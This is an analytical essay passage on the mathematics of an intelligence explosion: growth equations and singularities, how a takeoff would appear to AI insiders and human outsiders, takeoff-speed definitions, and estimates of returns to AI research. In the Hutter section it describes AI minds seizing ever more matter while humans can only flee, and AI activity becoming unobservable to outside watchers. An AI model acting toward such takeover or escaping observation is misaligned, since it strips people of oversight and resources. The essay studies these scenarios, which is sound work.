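The next table applies the test to several rules, each time starting from W = 2.

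| Computing speed | Time to reach infinity | Growth of W |
|---|---|---|
| V = √W | Unlimited | Quadratic |
| V = W | Unlimited | Exponential |
| V = W log W | Unlimited | Double-exponential |
| V = W (log W)² | 1.44 | Singularity |
| V = W^1.01 | 99.3 | Singularity |
| V = W² | 0.5 | Singularity |
| V = exp(W) | 0.135 | Singularity |

The test also shows how much later the singularity comes when Moravec weakens his assumption. If computers do all the research, starting from W = 0, the singularity comes after 1 unit of time for V = exp(W), 2 units for V = exp(√W), and 24 units for V = exp(W^(1/4)).

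So far, every operation has added the same amount to knowledge. If knowledge instead grows as the square root of cumulative computation C, the loop becomes dW/dt = V/(2W). Knowledge then grows exponentially if V = W², and only linearly if V = W. If knowledge grows as the logarithm of C, even V = exp(W) gives only dW/dt = 1, which is Moore's law again, with computers doing the work that people did before. A loop can therefore fail to run away even when knowledge strongly improves computers, because new knowledge takes too much computation. Economists call this diminishing returns to research.

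### Between exponential growth and a singularity

In 1999 Moravec could not solve the cases between V = W and V = W², and guessed that growth just short of a singularity would be "non-computably rapid". He settled the question in a 2003 note. The equation dx/dt = x(1 + log x) has the solution x = exp(exp(t) − 1), a double exponential without a singularity. Squaring the factor (1 + log x) gives x = exp(t/(1 − t)), which becomes infinite at t = 1. If that factor is not squared but multiplied by a further logarithm of the logarithm, the solution is a triple exponential, still without a singularity.

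Ord shows that such rules form an infinite family: W log W, W log W log(log W), and so on. Each lies just below the threshold, and raising its last factor to any power above 1 produces a singularity.

The family occupies a very narrow range, so it would hardly matter without some reason to expect a logarithm. Kurzweil gives one in his appendix. He argues that the benefit to each of a network's n users grows with log n, so the value of the whole network is proportional to n log n. He rejects the better-known n² rule of Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, because doubling the Internet does not double its value to any one person. Applied to knowledge, this gives dW/dt = W + W log W. Kurzweil's printed solution, exp(exp(t)), solves dW/dt = W log W instead, but the correct solution is also a double exponential.

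Kurzweil, Vinge and Moravec discussed these equations in *Singularity Math Trialogue*, a 2003 exchange. In the passage Sandberg quotes, Kurzweil finds it hard to justify in theory a growth rate proportional to a power of knowledge greater than 1. He thinks it feasible to justify one factor proportional to knowledge and another proportional to its logarithm. According to Ord, Kurzweil also argued that a finite world could hardly produce infinite knowledge.

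The network argument gives a mechanism, but it concerns the value of networks and may not apply to the rate of discovery. Because the world is finite, a singular equation must eventually fail, but so must a double exponential or an ordinary exponential. Finiteness is therefore no reason to prefer W log W.

Ord describes a version of the mechanism that is closer to research. Suppose there are W AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to log W because they learn a little from one another. Their total contribution is then proportional to W log W. He still thinks the range in which growth is superexponential but never singular is narrow, since duplicated work or increasingly difficult problems could easily push growth out of it. The range is much wider if each round of improvement takes a minimum time, which he calls the "generation time", because growth can then speed up without becoming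 singular.

Growth in this range can also stay far ahead of singular growth for a long time. For example, if two loops start from W = 2, one with V = W log W and the other with V = W^1.01, only the second has a singularity. But after 6.8 units of time, the second has reached about 2,400, while the first has passed 10^270.

### What a change of scale can alter

Moravec and Kurzweil chose units for knowledge that differ by a logarithm, which turns exponential growth into linear growth and double-exponential growth into exponential growth.

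For example, researchers usually measure chess programs in Elo points, a logarithmic scale based on the odds of winning. According to Ord, progress has been roughly linear in Elo points, which is equivalent to exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

But taking logarithms cannot remove a singularity. If a quantity passes every finite level before a certain date, so does its logarithm. For example, if x = 1/(1 − t), then x is a million when t is 0.999999, while the natural logarithm of x is only about 14, but both are infinite at t = 1. Similarly, in Moravec's case of research by computers alone, W = log(−1/t) and V = −1/t have their singularity at the same moment. Ord calls two scales "similar" if growth without bound on either implies growth without bound on the other, and the test gives the same result on all similar scales.

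Measuring progress on a bounded scale can remove the singularity. Suppose a machine makes ten errors in every thousand hours, and its engineers reduce this by one each year. The average time between errors is 100 hours at first, 200 after five years and 1,000 after nine years. After ten years it is infinite, because the machine no longer makes errors. The time between errors grows hyperbolically to a singularity, even though the error rate falls steadily to zero.

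Physicists would call this a coordinate singularity, because it comes from the choice of measure. Ord compares it to the infinity that appeared at the edge of a black hole in the first mathematical description of one. Physicists took decades to recognise that infinity as an artefact of their coordinates.

He gives the same warning about a common measure of AI progress, the time horizon used by the research organisation METR. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a system completes about half the time. A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on tasks of that kind but might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning. A singularity therefore means more in a quantity that can keep growing and that speeds up further research, and the average time between errors is a poor candidate on both counts.

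### Can anyone read the answer from data?

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, apply the convergence test, which mathematicians call Osgood's criterion, to a measure of AI capability, I. If dI/dt is always at least aI^p, with a positive and p above 1, capability becomes infinite no later than

T = I(0)^(1−p) / (a(p − 1))

If capability I grows at a rate of at most aI^p, where p is no greater than 1 and a stays bounded, there is no singularity. One proposal is to estimate p from records of past progress, by measuring the percentage increase in the speed of improvement for each one percent increase in capability.

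Ord argues that such a measurement cannot settle the question. Convergence depends on F at every level up to infinity, and slow growth in one range can give way to much faster growth in another. For example, if F is W log W, the measured exponent would be 1 + 1/(log W), which is 1.07 when W is a million and remains above 1 at every finite level, yet F never produces a singularity. This does not contradict the theorem of Jafari and colleagues, which requires a single p above 1 that works at all levels, but a finite record cannot establish that such a p exists.

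The exponent p also depends on the scale used to measure capability. A capability that grows exponentially has p = 1, while its logarithm grows linearly and has p = 0. This logarithmic rescaling of capability is a counterexample to the claim by Jafari and colleagues that p is the same under any order-preserving rescaling of the individual benchmark losses.

Ord still counts an exponent above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as some evidence against it. But he warns that rising growth rates alone don't indicate a singularity. If a measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, it would grow roughly as exp(0.05t²). This growth is superexponential, but the measure stays finite at every date and in the long run grows more slowly than a double exponential.

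### Singular models outside computing

Sandberg surveyed models from economics, population studies, urban research and computer science. He found that even small increasing returns, in which doubling a quantity more than doubles its growth, tend to produce radical growth.

Two loops together can produce increasing returns even when neither would alone. In a model by the economist Michael Kremer, technology grows at a rate proportional to the population multiplied by the existing level of technology. If the population were constant, technology would grow exponentially. But Kremer also assumes that better technology feeds more people, so the population grows at a rate proportional to the square of its size. The model has a singularity for the same reason as Solomonoff's, with people in place of machines.

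Cities provide another case. Sandberg describes research showing that several measures of wealth and innovation grow more than in proportion to a city's population. The resulting growth equation has a singularity if resources are sufficient. The researchers expect resources to run short first, causing the city to collapse unless an innovation removes the constraint. Growth then resumes, but the city needs further innovations at ever shorter intervals.

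Some economists choose their equations to avoid such results. Sandberg discusses a paper in which a history of knowledge is plausible only if knowledge never becomes infinite in finite time and never starts from zero at a definite date in the past. Among equations of the form dX/dt = gX^φ, only φ = 1, which gives exponential growth, meets both conditions. Sandberg replies that nobody needs such a simple model to hold for all time. This seems right, because excluding an equation for what it predicts at infinity gives no evidence about the next fifty years.

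The historical record is ambiguous. Several researchers found that human population roughly followed a hyperbolic curve, but it has fallen below the curve since about 1970. The economist Robin Hanson found that three periods of exponential growth, with doubling times of 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years, fit two million years of world economic output better than a hyperbola did. Growth that looks like one accelerating process may therefore be a few steady ones with rapid transitions between them.

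### What a singularity in a model means

If a growth equation has a singularity, it must stop describing the world before that date, as Sandberg's comparison with theories of gravity suggested. The cause might be a ceiling on capability, a shortage of materials or a limit on how quickly each round of improvement can follow the last, but the model doesn't show which.

The equation can still be right about earlier dates, just as population growth really did accelerate before 1970, even though it stopped following the hyperbola afterwards. Ord points out that a hyperbolic model will probably fail at an earlier date than an exponential one, but not necessarily at a lower level, because hyperbolic growth reaches high levels so quickly.

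The predicted date can be more informative than the predicted size. In Solomonoff's model with R = 0.1, the community reaches the hundredfold level only six weeks before it becomes infinite, so the forecast date is almost the same for either. That date depends on the equations holding until then, which would require the most from the hardware industry in the final year.

Kurzweil (2006) explains in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* that by "singularity" he has in mind the event horizon around a black hole, where density is finite but an outside observer has difficulty seeing any further. This meaning doesn't require infinity, so he can predict a singularity while preferring an equation without a mathematical singularity. His double exponential has no special date, so where the horizon lies depends on how much change people can follow.

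## Would it feel like a shock or like more of the same growth?

How much change a mind can follow depends partly on how fast it thinks. A mind running on a computer thinks faster as its hardware gets faster, so it experiences more subjective time in each calendar year. The same growth can therefore look steady to the machines doing the research and explosive to humans.

### One process on two clocks

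Hutter quotes a short version of this argument that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. Computing speed doubles every two years while people do the research. Once AIs do it, speed should double every two years of their own working time. The first doubling after AIs match humans takes two calendar years. The AIs then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

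2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

In this version, speed rises in jumps. If it rises continuously, the AIs benefit from every small improvement at once and reach the singularity sooner. Let s be the number of subjective years since the start and V the speed compared with the start, so that V = 2^(s/2). A subjective year then takes 1/V calendar years, and the total calendar time is

T = ∫ 2^(−s/2) ds, taken from 0 to infinity, = 2/ln 2, or about 2.89 years

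| Subjective years passed | Speed | Calendar years, in jumps | Calendar years, continuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2.16 |
| 6 | 8 | 3.5 | 2.52 |
| 10 | 32 | 3.88 | 2.80 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 3.996 | 2.883 |
| No end | No limit | 4 | 2.885 |

The AIs see speed grow by 41% per subjective year forever. In calendar time, speed follows the hyperbola V = T/(T − t), as in Moravec's case of research by computers alone, and becomes infinite at t = T. The AIs never experience this singularity, because infinitely many of their subjective years come before it.

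The contrast remains even if computer speed never becomes infinite. If the growth stops when computers are about a million times faster, the AIs will have had forty years of steady growth, while people outside will have had less than three years of ever faster growth.

On his website, Yudkowsky calls everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete". That includes his 1996 argument, though he doesn't explain there what is wrong with it. His later essay *Sustained Strong Recursion* asks how fast the chip maker Intel would improve its products if its engineers had only the computers of 1998, or had computers from ten years in the future. He thinks it would be a mistake to expect the old computers to push progress back to the yearly gains of 1998. But this thought experiment changes only the engineers' tools, and the engineers still think at human speed. The 1996 argument requires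 the researchers themselves, and everything else their work depends on, to run on the faster chips.

### What insiders and outsiders could observe

Hutter distinguishes insiders, the software minds taking part in the process, from outsiders, the ordinary people watching it. What the insiders notice depends on how their society uses its extra computation.

If an intelligence explosion speeds up every mind and its virtual surroundings equally, nobody inside the virtual world can tell from within. If everything there runs twice as fast, thoughts, conversations and virtual sunsets take half as long by an outside clock, but the clocks inside also run twice as fast. The insiders could notice the change only by looking out at the real world, where people would seem slower, though no less intelligent. If the speed-up were hyperbolic, the outside universe would seem to slow down until it almost stopped.

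Hutter compares this to a fall into a black hole, with the roles reversed. An astronaut who falls in reaches the centre in a finite time by his own watch, while a distant observer sees him slow down and never cross the edge. In the speed explosion, insiders experience an endless future, while outsiders see the explosion end on a definite date.

The society could instead use the computation to add more minds, each running at the old speed. It would then produce more inventions per calendar year, but no individual would become much more intelligent. The society as a whole might become more intelligent, as an ant colony seems cleverer than an ant. Hutter isn't convinced, because he sees no clear link between how many people take part in a decision and how intelligent it is.

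The answer changes if each mind gets more computation for its own thinking. Hutter expects competition for resources to favour the minds that use them best, so individuals should become more intelligent and approach AIXI, a theoretical agent that makes the best possible decisions if it has unlimited computation. An insider could in principle notice this progress, for example by comparing its decisions with its earlier ones or with those of neighbours that have less computation.

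Even then, it might not look like an explosion. Hutter uses a measure of intelligence that runs from zero to one, with AIXI at the top, so the numerical gain is limited. He suspects that humans are far from the top but can't rule out that they are already close. He also allows that near the top a tiny numerical advantage might decide which agents survive.

How the explosion looks to outsiders depends largely on whether it is directed inward or outward. In an inward explosion, a fixed amount of matter becomes a better and better computer. At first, outsiders can record what the insiders do and study it in slow motion, though they fall further behind. Later, their recording equipment is too slow, and they can measure only coarse physical properties such as heat. The insiders might send explanations at a speed humans can digest, but a human brain can take in only a limited amount. The insiders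 also have good reasons to compress their data, and perfectly compressed data looks like random noise.

In an outward explosion, the insiders turn more and more matter into computers. Outsiders have to compete with them for resources, and Hutter thinks they could only flee, and not for long. They would certainly feel a shock, even if they didn't understand the intelligence behind it at all.

Hutter concludes that an intelligence explosion might be unobservable from both inside and outside. This is convincing for a uniform speed-up, but less so if minds differ in speed and intelligence, as he expects they would in practice, because the slower ones could then see the others pulling ahead.

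### When the speed-up is uneven

A uniform speed-up is possible only in a world that consists entirely of computation. Researchers who need anything from the physical world have to wait for it. To a mind running a thousand times faster than a human, a one-month experiment would seem to last about 83 years.

Yudkowsky's argument leaves no time for such experiments near the end. In the continuous version, the speed reaches 35 times the human level after about ten subjective years, when less than a calendar month is left, and passes a thousand times when about a day is left. A month-long experiment started with less than a month left can't finish before the predicted singularity, so it can't contribute to reaching it.

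Suppose instead that every doubling of speed requires one such experiment. Outsiders would see explosive growth, with speed doubling every calendar month and computers becoming a thousand times faster in ten months. Insiders would find progress slow, because the experiment would last one month for them the first time, 2.7 years when they run 32 times faster, and 85 years when they run 1,024 times faster. By their own clock, speed would grow only linearly.

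### Steady growth with rare jumps

Economic history gives some idea of how people outside the computers might experience faster growth. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) describes three periods of exponential growth, called hunting, farming and industry, that fit world output better than a hyperbola does. Growth is steady within each period, so the shock comes from the change in doubling time between them.

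To allow for sudden and gradual changes, Hanson combined the output x of the old mode with the output y of the new one as

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

With a = 1, the total is the sum of the two modes. With a large a, the total stays close to the larger mode, so the growth rate changes abruptly when the new mode overtakes the old. With a close to zero, the change is very gradual. The best-fitting a was 2.4 for the move from hunting to farming, which competed for the same land and labour. For the move to industry it was 0.094, perhaps because better farming freed workers for factories and better machines improved farming. By this estimate, the industrial mode, with its underlying doubling time of 6.3 years, would not overtake the older one until 2020.

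If the next jump is as large as one of the earlier ones, the same model gives a new doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson worked out how this might begin if the new growth mode arrived as gradually as industry did. In the first year that anyone could notice the change, the growth rate would rise by 6% of its previous value, for example from 4% to 4.24%. Within six years, the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

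He also checked what his models would have predicted from data up to 1900. A simple sum of four exponentials predicted 35-fold growth in world output over the twentieth century, and the actual figure was 37-fold. The three-mode version predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it dated the industrial mode's arrival 40 years too late. Its estimate of the new doubling time was almost unchanged, at 6.4 years. The model may therefore be better at predicting how fast a new mode grows than when it arrives, although one test is weak evidence.

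Ten years later, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson estimated that earlier jumps had made growth 60 to 250 times faster. He predicted that after another such jump the economy would double "in somewhere from a week to a month". But he started from a current doubling time of 15 years, which would give three weeks to three months. The shorter range roughly fits the 6.3-year doubling time in his earlier model.

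The evidence for another jump is thin. Human economies have gone through only two, and estimates of early output depend on guesses about prehistoric populations. In a discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a researcher who had built his own mathematical model of this history warned that the data may be too poor for fancy mathematics to add much. *Phase transitions and AGI* raises a similar objection to predicting the date of the next jump, because we know of so few intervals between jumps. Hanson himself wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, in the December 2000 version of his paper.

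Even a real jump in growth may be hard to recognise while it happens. A commenter on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* imagines American output doubling in 15 years and then again in seven. A cautious observer would wait until the end of those seven years to say that growth had perhaps entered a faster mode.

Few people alive have seen growth accelerate for long. In *Hyperbolic growth*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano lists how long world output took to double each time since the year 0. The doublings up to 1975 took 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years. The next took 20 years, and the one after that took even longer. Someone born in 1900 lived through a marked acceleration, which had given way to a slowdown by the time people born in 1975 were growing up.

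### How slow is a slow takeoff?

People who expect AI to speed up growth disagree about how much warning there will be. According to the research project AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if months or years, and fast if minutes to days. These definitions don't specify when a takeoff begins or ends. Christiano therefore defined a slow takeoff by its effect on the economy, as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year.

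A four-year doubling means growth of 19% a year, several times the present rate. A takeoff that Christiano calls slow could easily count as moderate in Bostrom's terms. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that a slow takeoff is more likely, because somebody will probably build a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI first, and that version would already transform the economy.

*A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example of how little warning this definition guarantees. In the example, AI can replace human workers in every task, and AI output triples every year. The table holds human output constant at 100 and counts years from when AI output equals it.

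| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth since the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| −3 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2.4% |
| −2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7.1% |
| −1 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 0 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 1 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output grows by 98% in the four years up to year 0, and a little ordinary growth in human output would make that a full doubling, so the takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition. Yet AI's share of the economy rises from about 1% at the start of that period to three-quarters five years later.

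AI output grows at the same percentage rate throughout. The economy as a whole accelerates because the fast-growing part is at first too small to affect the total and then becomes most of it. Year 0 would therefore look like a break from past growth to people who followed the whole economy, but not to people who followed AI output.

The warning also depends heavily on how fast AI output grows. If it grew fivefold a year, the first one-year doubling of total output would begin when AI output reached a third of human output. Over the previous four years, total output would have grown by only about a third, plus any growth in human output, so this would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition.

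Tom Davidson, who has modelled AI takeoff, has a similar view. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports that he expects AI to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and to far exceed human ability within another year. The article compares this to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope is continuous but still terrifying.

### Smooth curves and short deadlines

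People tend to judge change in proportion to what they are used to, which is one reason to expect the growth to feel gradual. A reader, Kevin Kenny, made this point in a comment on *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, in which the computer scientist Ed Felten argues that exponential growth is common and unremarkable. A clerk might need a minute to make a ledger entry, while a punched-card machine might need a hundredth of a second. Gaining a hundred operations per second was an enormous change then, but nobody would notice the same gain on a machine that already performs a billion.

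Felten also claimed that almost nothing in nature or society grows superexponentially. Christiano replied in the comments that human population once grew by 0.001% a year, then by 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%. Growth of that kind would not feel steady even to people who perceive change proportionally, because the percentage rises.

Growth at a constant percentage rate can surprise people who expect a quantity to keep rising by the same amount each year. Psychologists call the tendency to underestimate compound growth exponential growth bias. Suppose a quantity doubles every year and has just risen from 8 to 16. Someone who expects it to keep gaining 8 a year predicts 56 after five years, but it reaches 512, about nine times as much. If they then make a new five-year forecast the same way, they will be wrong by the same factor, so even steady growth can feel like a series of shocks.

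In *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman (2025), the head of OpenAI, writes, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He says it has so far been much less weird than it seemed it should be, and he expects living through the rest to feel "impressive but manageable". Exponential progress, he explains, always looks vertical when you look ahead and flat when you look back, although it is one smooth curve. He asks readers to remember how a prediction of near-human AI by 2025 would have sounded in 2020, and to compare that with how the five years felt.

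Altman's description of the curve is correct for any exponential, but it doesn't show that the next stretch will be manageable. Davidson's forecast is smooth too. The five years to 2025 are better evidence, but people still did most of the research during that period. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi praises Altman for publishing his thoughts but accuses him of trying to convince readers that everything will be fine, when Zvi thinks that by default it will not be. This objection is mostly about where the curve leads, since a change could be gradual enough for everyone to follow and still end badly.

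Fortune (2026) reported in July that Altman had begun to look beyond superintelligence and was thinking about "what is the next thing" for the first time in more than a decade. This is some evidence of how near he believes superintelligence to be, but not much evidence of how workers or governments experience the pace. The article also cites Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of people and computers around 2045. Those sixteen years would give people far more time to adapt than Davidson's estimate does.

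Slow adoption could also make the change feel less like a shock. Hanson argued in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998) that the economy needs many inputs at once and can grow only as fast as the slowest of them allows. Computers were quickly getting cheaper, but training people who understood both computers and a particular industry was not. Even free electricity would make little immediate difference, since consumers mostly pay for its delivery. He concluded that the world economy takes a long time to absorb even a technology as widely useful as the computer.

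In a later article for IEEE Spectrum, Hanson identifies machines that could replace most human labour as the exception. About two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so such machines would remove the largest bottleneck. Companies could also copy a trained machine worker for little more than the cost of a software update. Slow adoption in the past is therefore weaker evidence about machines that can do nearly every job than about better tools for people.

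Vinge expected a break because machines would create still more intelligent machines in less and less time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a different case that doesn't depend on minds beyond human understanding. It asks readers to imagine the discoveries and political changes from 1925 to 2025 happening within ten years. People would walk on the moon less than four years after the first nonstop flight across the Pacific. The Second World War would last about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis would be over in 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

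If everything accelerated equally, including human thought, history would take the same course in less time, as in Hutter's uniformly accelerated world. But in the paper's scenario, people still think, argue and learn at the old speed, and elections keep their schedules. The paper compares their position to living through the actual century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the missile crisis negotiations, later wrote that a twenty-four-hour deadline would probably have led to a different and much riskier decision.

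The paper argues that such a decade is likely because AI research effort, measured by the number of human researchers needed to do the same work, is growing much faster than human research effort. It estimates that each year, efficiency gains let the same hardware run ten times as many AI systems, and new hardware multiplies the number by a further 2.5. Together, these make AI research effort grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5%.

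As in the table of AI output, a constant growth rate can produce a sudden change in the total. If human effort stayed the same and AI effort grew 25-fold every year, total effort would grow by 92% in the year before AI effort caught up with human effort. It would have grown by 4% the previous year, and it would grow by 1,200% the following year.

Discoveries may not grow as fast as computation, since more effort may bring diminishing returns. The paper also predicts uneven progress, with the largest gains in fields such as mathematics and computer science and smaller ones where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development. In the same year, a mathematician might see a lifetime's work overtaken while a patient waiting for a new drug notices hardly any change.

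## Do new ideas become harder to find faster than computation grows?

Economists have a standard equation for how much progress a given amount of research brings, which Charles Jones proposed in 1995. It concerns the level of technology, A. For a whole economy, A measures how much people produce with the same labour and equipment. For software, it measures how much a program achieves with the same number of operations. If L is the research input, such as the number of researchers at work, then

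(dA/dt)/A = δ L^λ A^(−β)

The left side is the percentage growth rate of A, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, but if λ is 0.5, doubling the speed takes four times as many researchers. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If β is 1, the same researchers achieve only half the percentage growth once A has doubled.

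More research speeds up growth and a higher A slows it down, so if L grows steadily, the two effects end up in balance. Let n be the growth rate of L and g the growth rate of A. Taking logarithms of the equation and differentiating gives

(dg/dt)/g = λn − βg

The growth rate g rises when it is below λn/β and falls when it is above, so the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of L. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research.

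For example, if returns are 1/3 and research input grows fivefold a year, A grows by a factor of 5^(1/3), or about 1.7, each year. Each doubling of A takes eight times as much research input as the one before, but A still grows exponentially because the input does. A follows the power law from the earlier comparison of knowledge with computation, with exponent λ/β.

If the input L stops growing, it no longer offsets the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, and growth in A slows. For example, if β is 3 and A initially grows at 10% a year, then with L constant its growth rate falls to 2.5% after ten years and to 1% after thirty.

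### How fast the difficulty has risen

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb tried to measure how research productivity has changed in fields including computer chips, crops and medicine. They defined research productivity as growth per unit of research input. For the American economy as a whole, they used growth in total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital that produced it. They measured research input as investment in intellectual property divided by the earnings of men with at least four years of college.

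*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) re-examines these data. From 1948 to 2014, productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research input by 5.15%, so productivity rose about two and a half times while research input rose almost thirtyfold. Assuming that λ is 1, Bloom and his co-authors had estimated β at about 3.1 and returns to research at 0.32, which means that each doubling of productivity takes between eight and nine times as much research as the last. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) summarises similar results for single industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady growth has also required more and more research.

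The new estimate of returns for the whole economy, 0.25, is close to the old one, but Erdil and colleagues found only weak evidence that the measured research input affects productivity. Research input and productivity rose so smoothly together that 67 years of data amount to about three independent observations for telling λ and β apart. A standard test could not rule out that λ is zero, in which case productivity would have grown just as fast without the extra researchers.

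The problem is most likely the measure of research input. Bloom and his co-authors wanted to include the price of light, which has fallen enormously, but they didn't know how to count the many kinds of research that had contributed, from electric generators to LEDs. Productivity has even more sources. A college graduate in 1949 was also a different kind of worker from one in 2015. In 2021, Guzey and colleagues objected that reasonable changes to the input measure change the results, especially for Moore's law.

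This criticism weakens the evidence that ideas are getting harder to find, but it doesn't help the case for an intelligence explosion. If extra human researchers made no difference to progress, there would be little reason to expect much from extra artificial ones. If more research does bring more progress, growing difficulty is the obvious explanation for why almost thirty times as much research did not speed up productivity growth.

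### When AI supplies the researchers

In Jones's equation, the number of researchers comes from outside. Now suppose that AI can do research as well as people can, and let A be its efficiency, the amount of research work it does per operation. The research input is then computing speed multiplied by efficiency:

L = VA

Substituting this into Jones's equation, as Ord does with slightly different letters, gives

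dA/dt = δ V^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Higher efficiency still makes further improvements harder to find, but it now also adds researchers. If V is constant, the percentage growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises as A grows if λ is greater than β and falls if λ is smaller.

The literature uses r for two different numbers. In most economic papers, r is λ/β, while Ord uses it for the exponent 1 + λ − β. Both equal 1 where growth starts to accelerate, but they differ elsewhere. For example, with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.3, λ/β is 2 and Ord's exponent is 1.3.

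A loop with returns below 1 can still matter a great deal if computing speed keeps growing for other reasons, such as investment in new chips. The research input then grows at the combined rate of V and A. If v is the growth rate of V, efficiency settles at a growth rate of

g = v (λ/β) / (1 − λ/β)

If computing speed grows fivefold a year and returns to research are 1/3, efficiency would grow about 2.2-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold if the number of researchers grew only as fast as computing speed. With returns of 1/2, efficiency would grow fivefold a year, as fast as computing speed. With returns of 0.8, it would eventually grow 625-fold a year, though reaching that rate would take time and something else would probably stop it first. Returns must exceed 1 only if the loop has to sustain itself on a fixed amount of hardware.

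### Estimates for software

The whole-economy estimates of 0.25 to 0.32 are far below that threshold. Software may be different, since improving a program doesn't require new machines or materials. Several researchers have estimated its returns separately.

The best data come from computer chess. Stockfish is an open-source chess program whose developers test every proposed change by playing versions against each other. Erdil and colleagues converted its gains in playing strength into the equivalent savings in computation and used the number of tests per day as the research input. They estimated λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48, which gives returns of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. The amount of testing does seem to affect progress here, though the developers may have run more tests when they had promising ideas.

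For each of four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only one figure for how fast software had improved, and they measured research input by the number of people publishing papers. They combined these figures with a very broad starting assumption about the exponents. Reinforcement learning, in the table below, trains a program through rewards, and satisfiability solvers look for a way to make a complicated logical formula true.

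| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Returns to research | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Satisfiability solvers | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |

All four central estimates are above 1, but three of the ranges extend well below it. The exception is satisfiability solvers, where the figure for progress is a rough inference. It is based on a paper's report that better algorithms contributed at least as much as better hardware, and on hardware efficiency doubling every two years.

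A field can progress quickly even when its returns to research are low. Computer vision improved more than twice as fast as satisfiability solvers, but the figures imply that its number of authors grew by about 90% a year, against 9% for the solvers. Progress was therefore much faster for solvers relative to the growth in researchers. Estimates of returns also depend heavily on who is counted as a researcher. A new field starts with few specialists, so a narrow count can grow much faster than a broad one and give a much lower estimate of returns.

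Estimates from other data overlap with these. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) lists a range of 1 to 4 from Eth and Davidson (2025), a central estimate of 1.2 for computer vision from Davidson and Houlden, and a central estimate of 1.89 for language models, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21, from Ho and Whitfill. Of the estimates for current AI, Ho and Whitfill's is the most favourable to an explosion.

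A simpler method divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input. It gives the right answer if both have grown exponentially for long enough, but can mislead otherwise. For Stockfish, efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so the simple method gives returns of 2.4. That is almost three times the more careful estimate, which, unlike 2.4, is below the threshold.

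Counting only researchers as research input is another likely source of error. Erdil and colleagues note that software may also have improved because researchers had more computing power for experiments. If so, total research input grew faster than the number of researchers, and the estimated returns are too high.

### Why the threshold is not a cliff

Many of the estimates are close to 1, and returns just below 1 would slow progress only gradually. If AI research had the exponents of computer chess and computing speed stayed constant, returns would be below 1, but each doubling of efficiency would take only 6% longer than the last. Ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, would take about 13 times as long as the first doubling.

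Exchanging the two exponents, so that λ is 0.48 and β is 0.39, makes each doubling take about 6% less time than the last and gives the model a finite-time singularity. The first ten doublings together take about eight times as long as the first one. If the first doubling took six months, efficiency would rise a thousandfold in about four years, compared with six and a half years in the case that slows down.

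The sign of λ − β therefore determines what happens in the very long run, but for the first thousandfold gain it matters much less than the loop's initial speed, and less than whether the exponents stay constant over that range.

### More copies or better minds

The equation L = VA treats a more efficient AI as more researchers. Tadepalli objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students could outperform Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The alternative model divides AI research into many tasks, some of which only people can do. AI progress raises both what Tadepalli calls capability, the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, the work it does per operation on those tasks.

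Making AI more efficient and widening the range of tasks it can do cannot replace each other. If AI can do half of the tasks in research, even an unlimited supply of AI labour makes research only about six times as productive under Tadepalli's central assumptions, because people still have to do the rest. If it can do 90%, the limit is about 370 times. But when AI learns to do more tasks without becoming more efficient, the same computing power is spread more thinly across them. An explosion on fixed hardware therefore requires returns above 1 for both kinds of progress.

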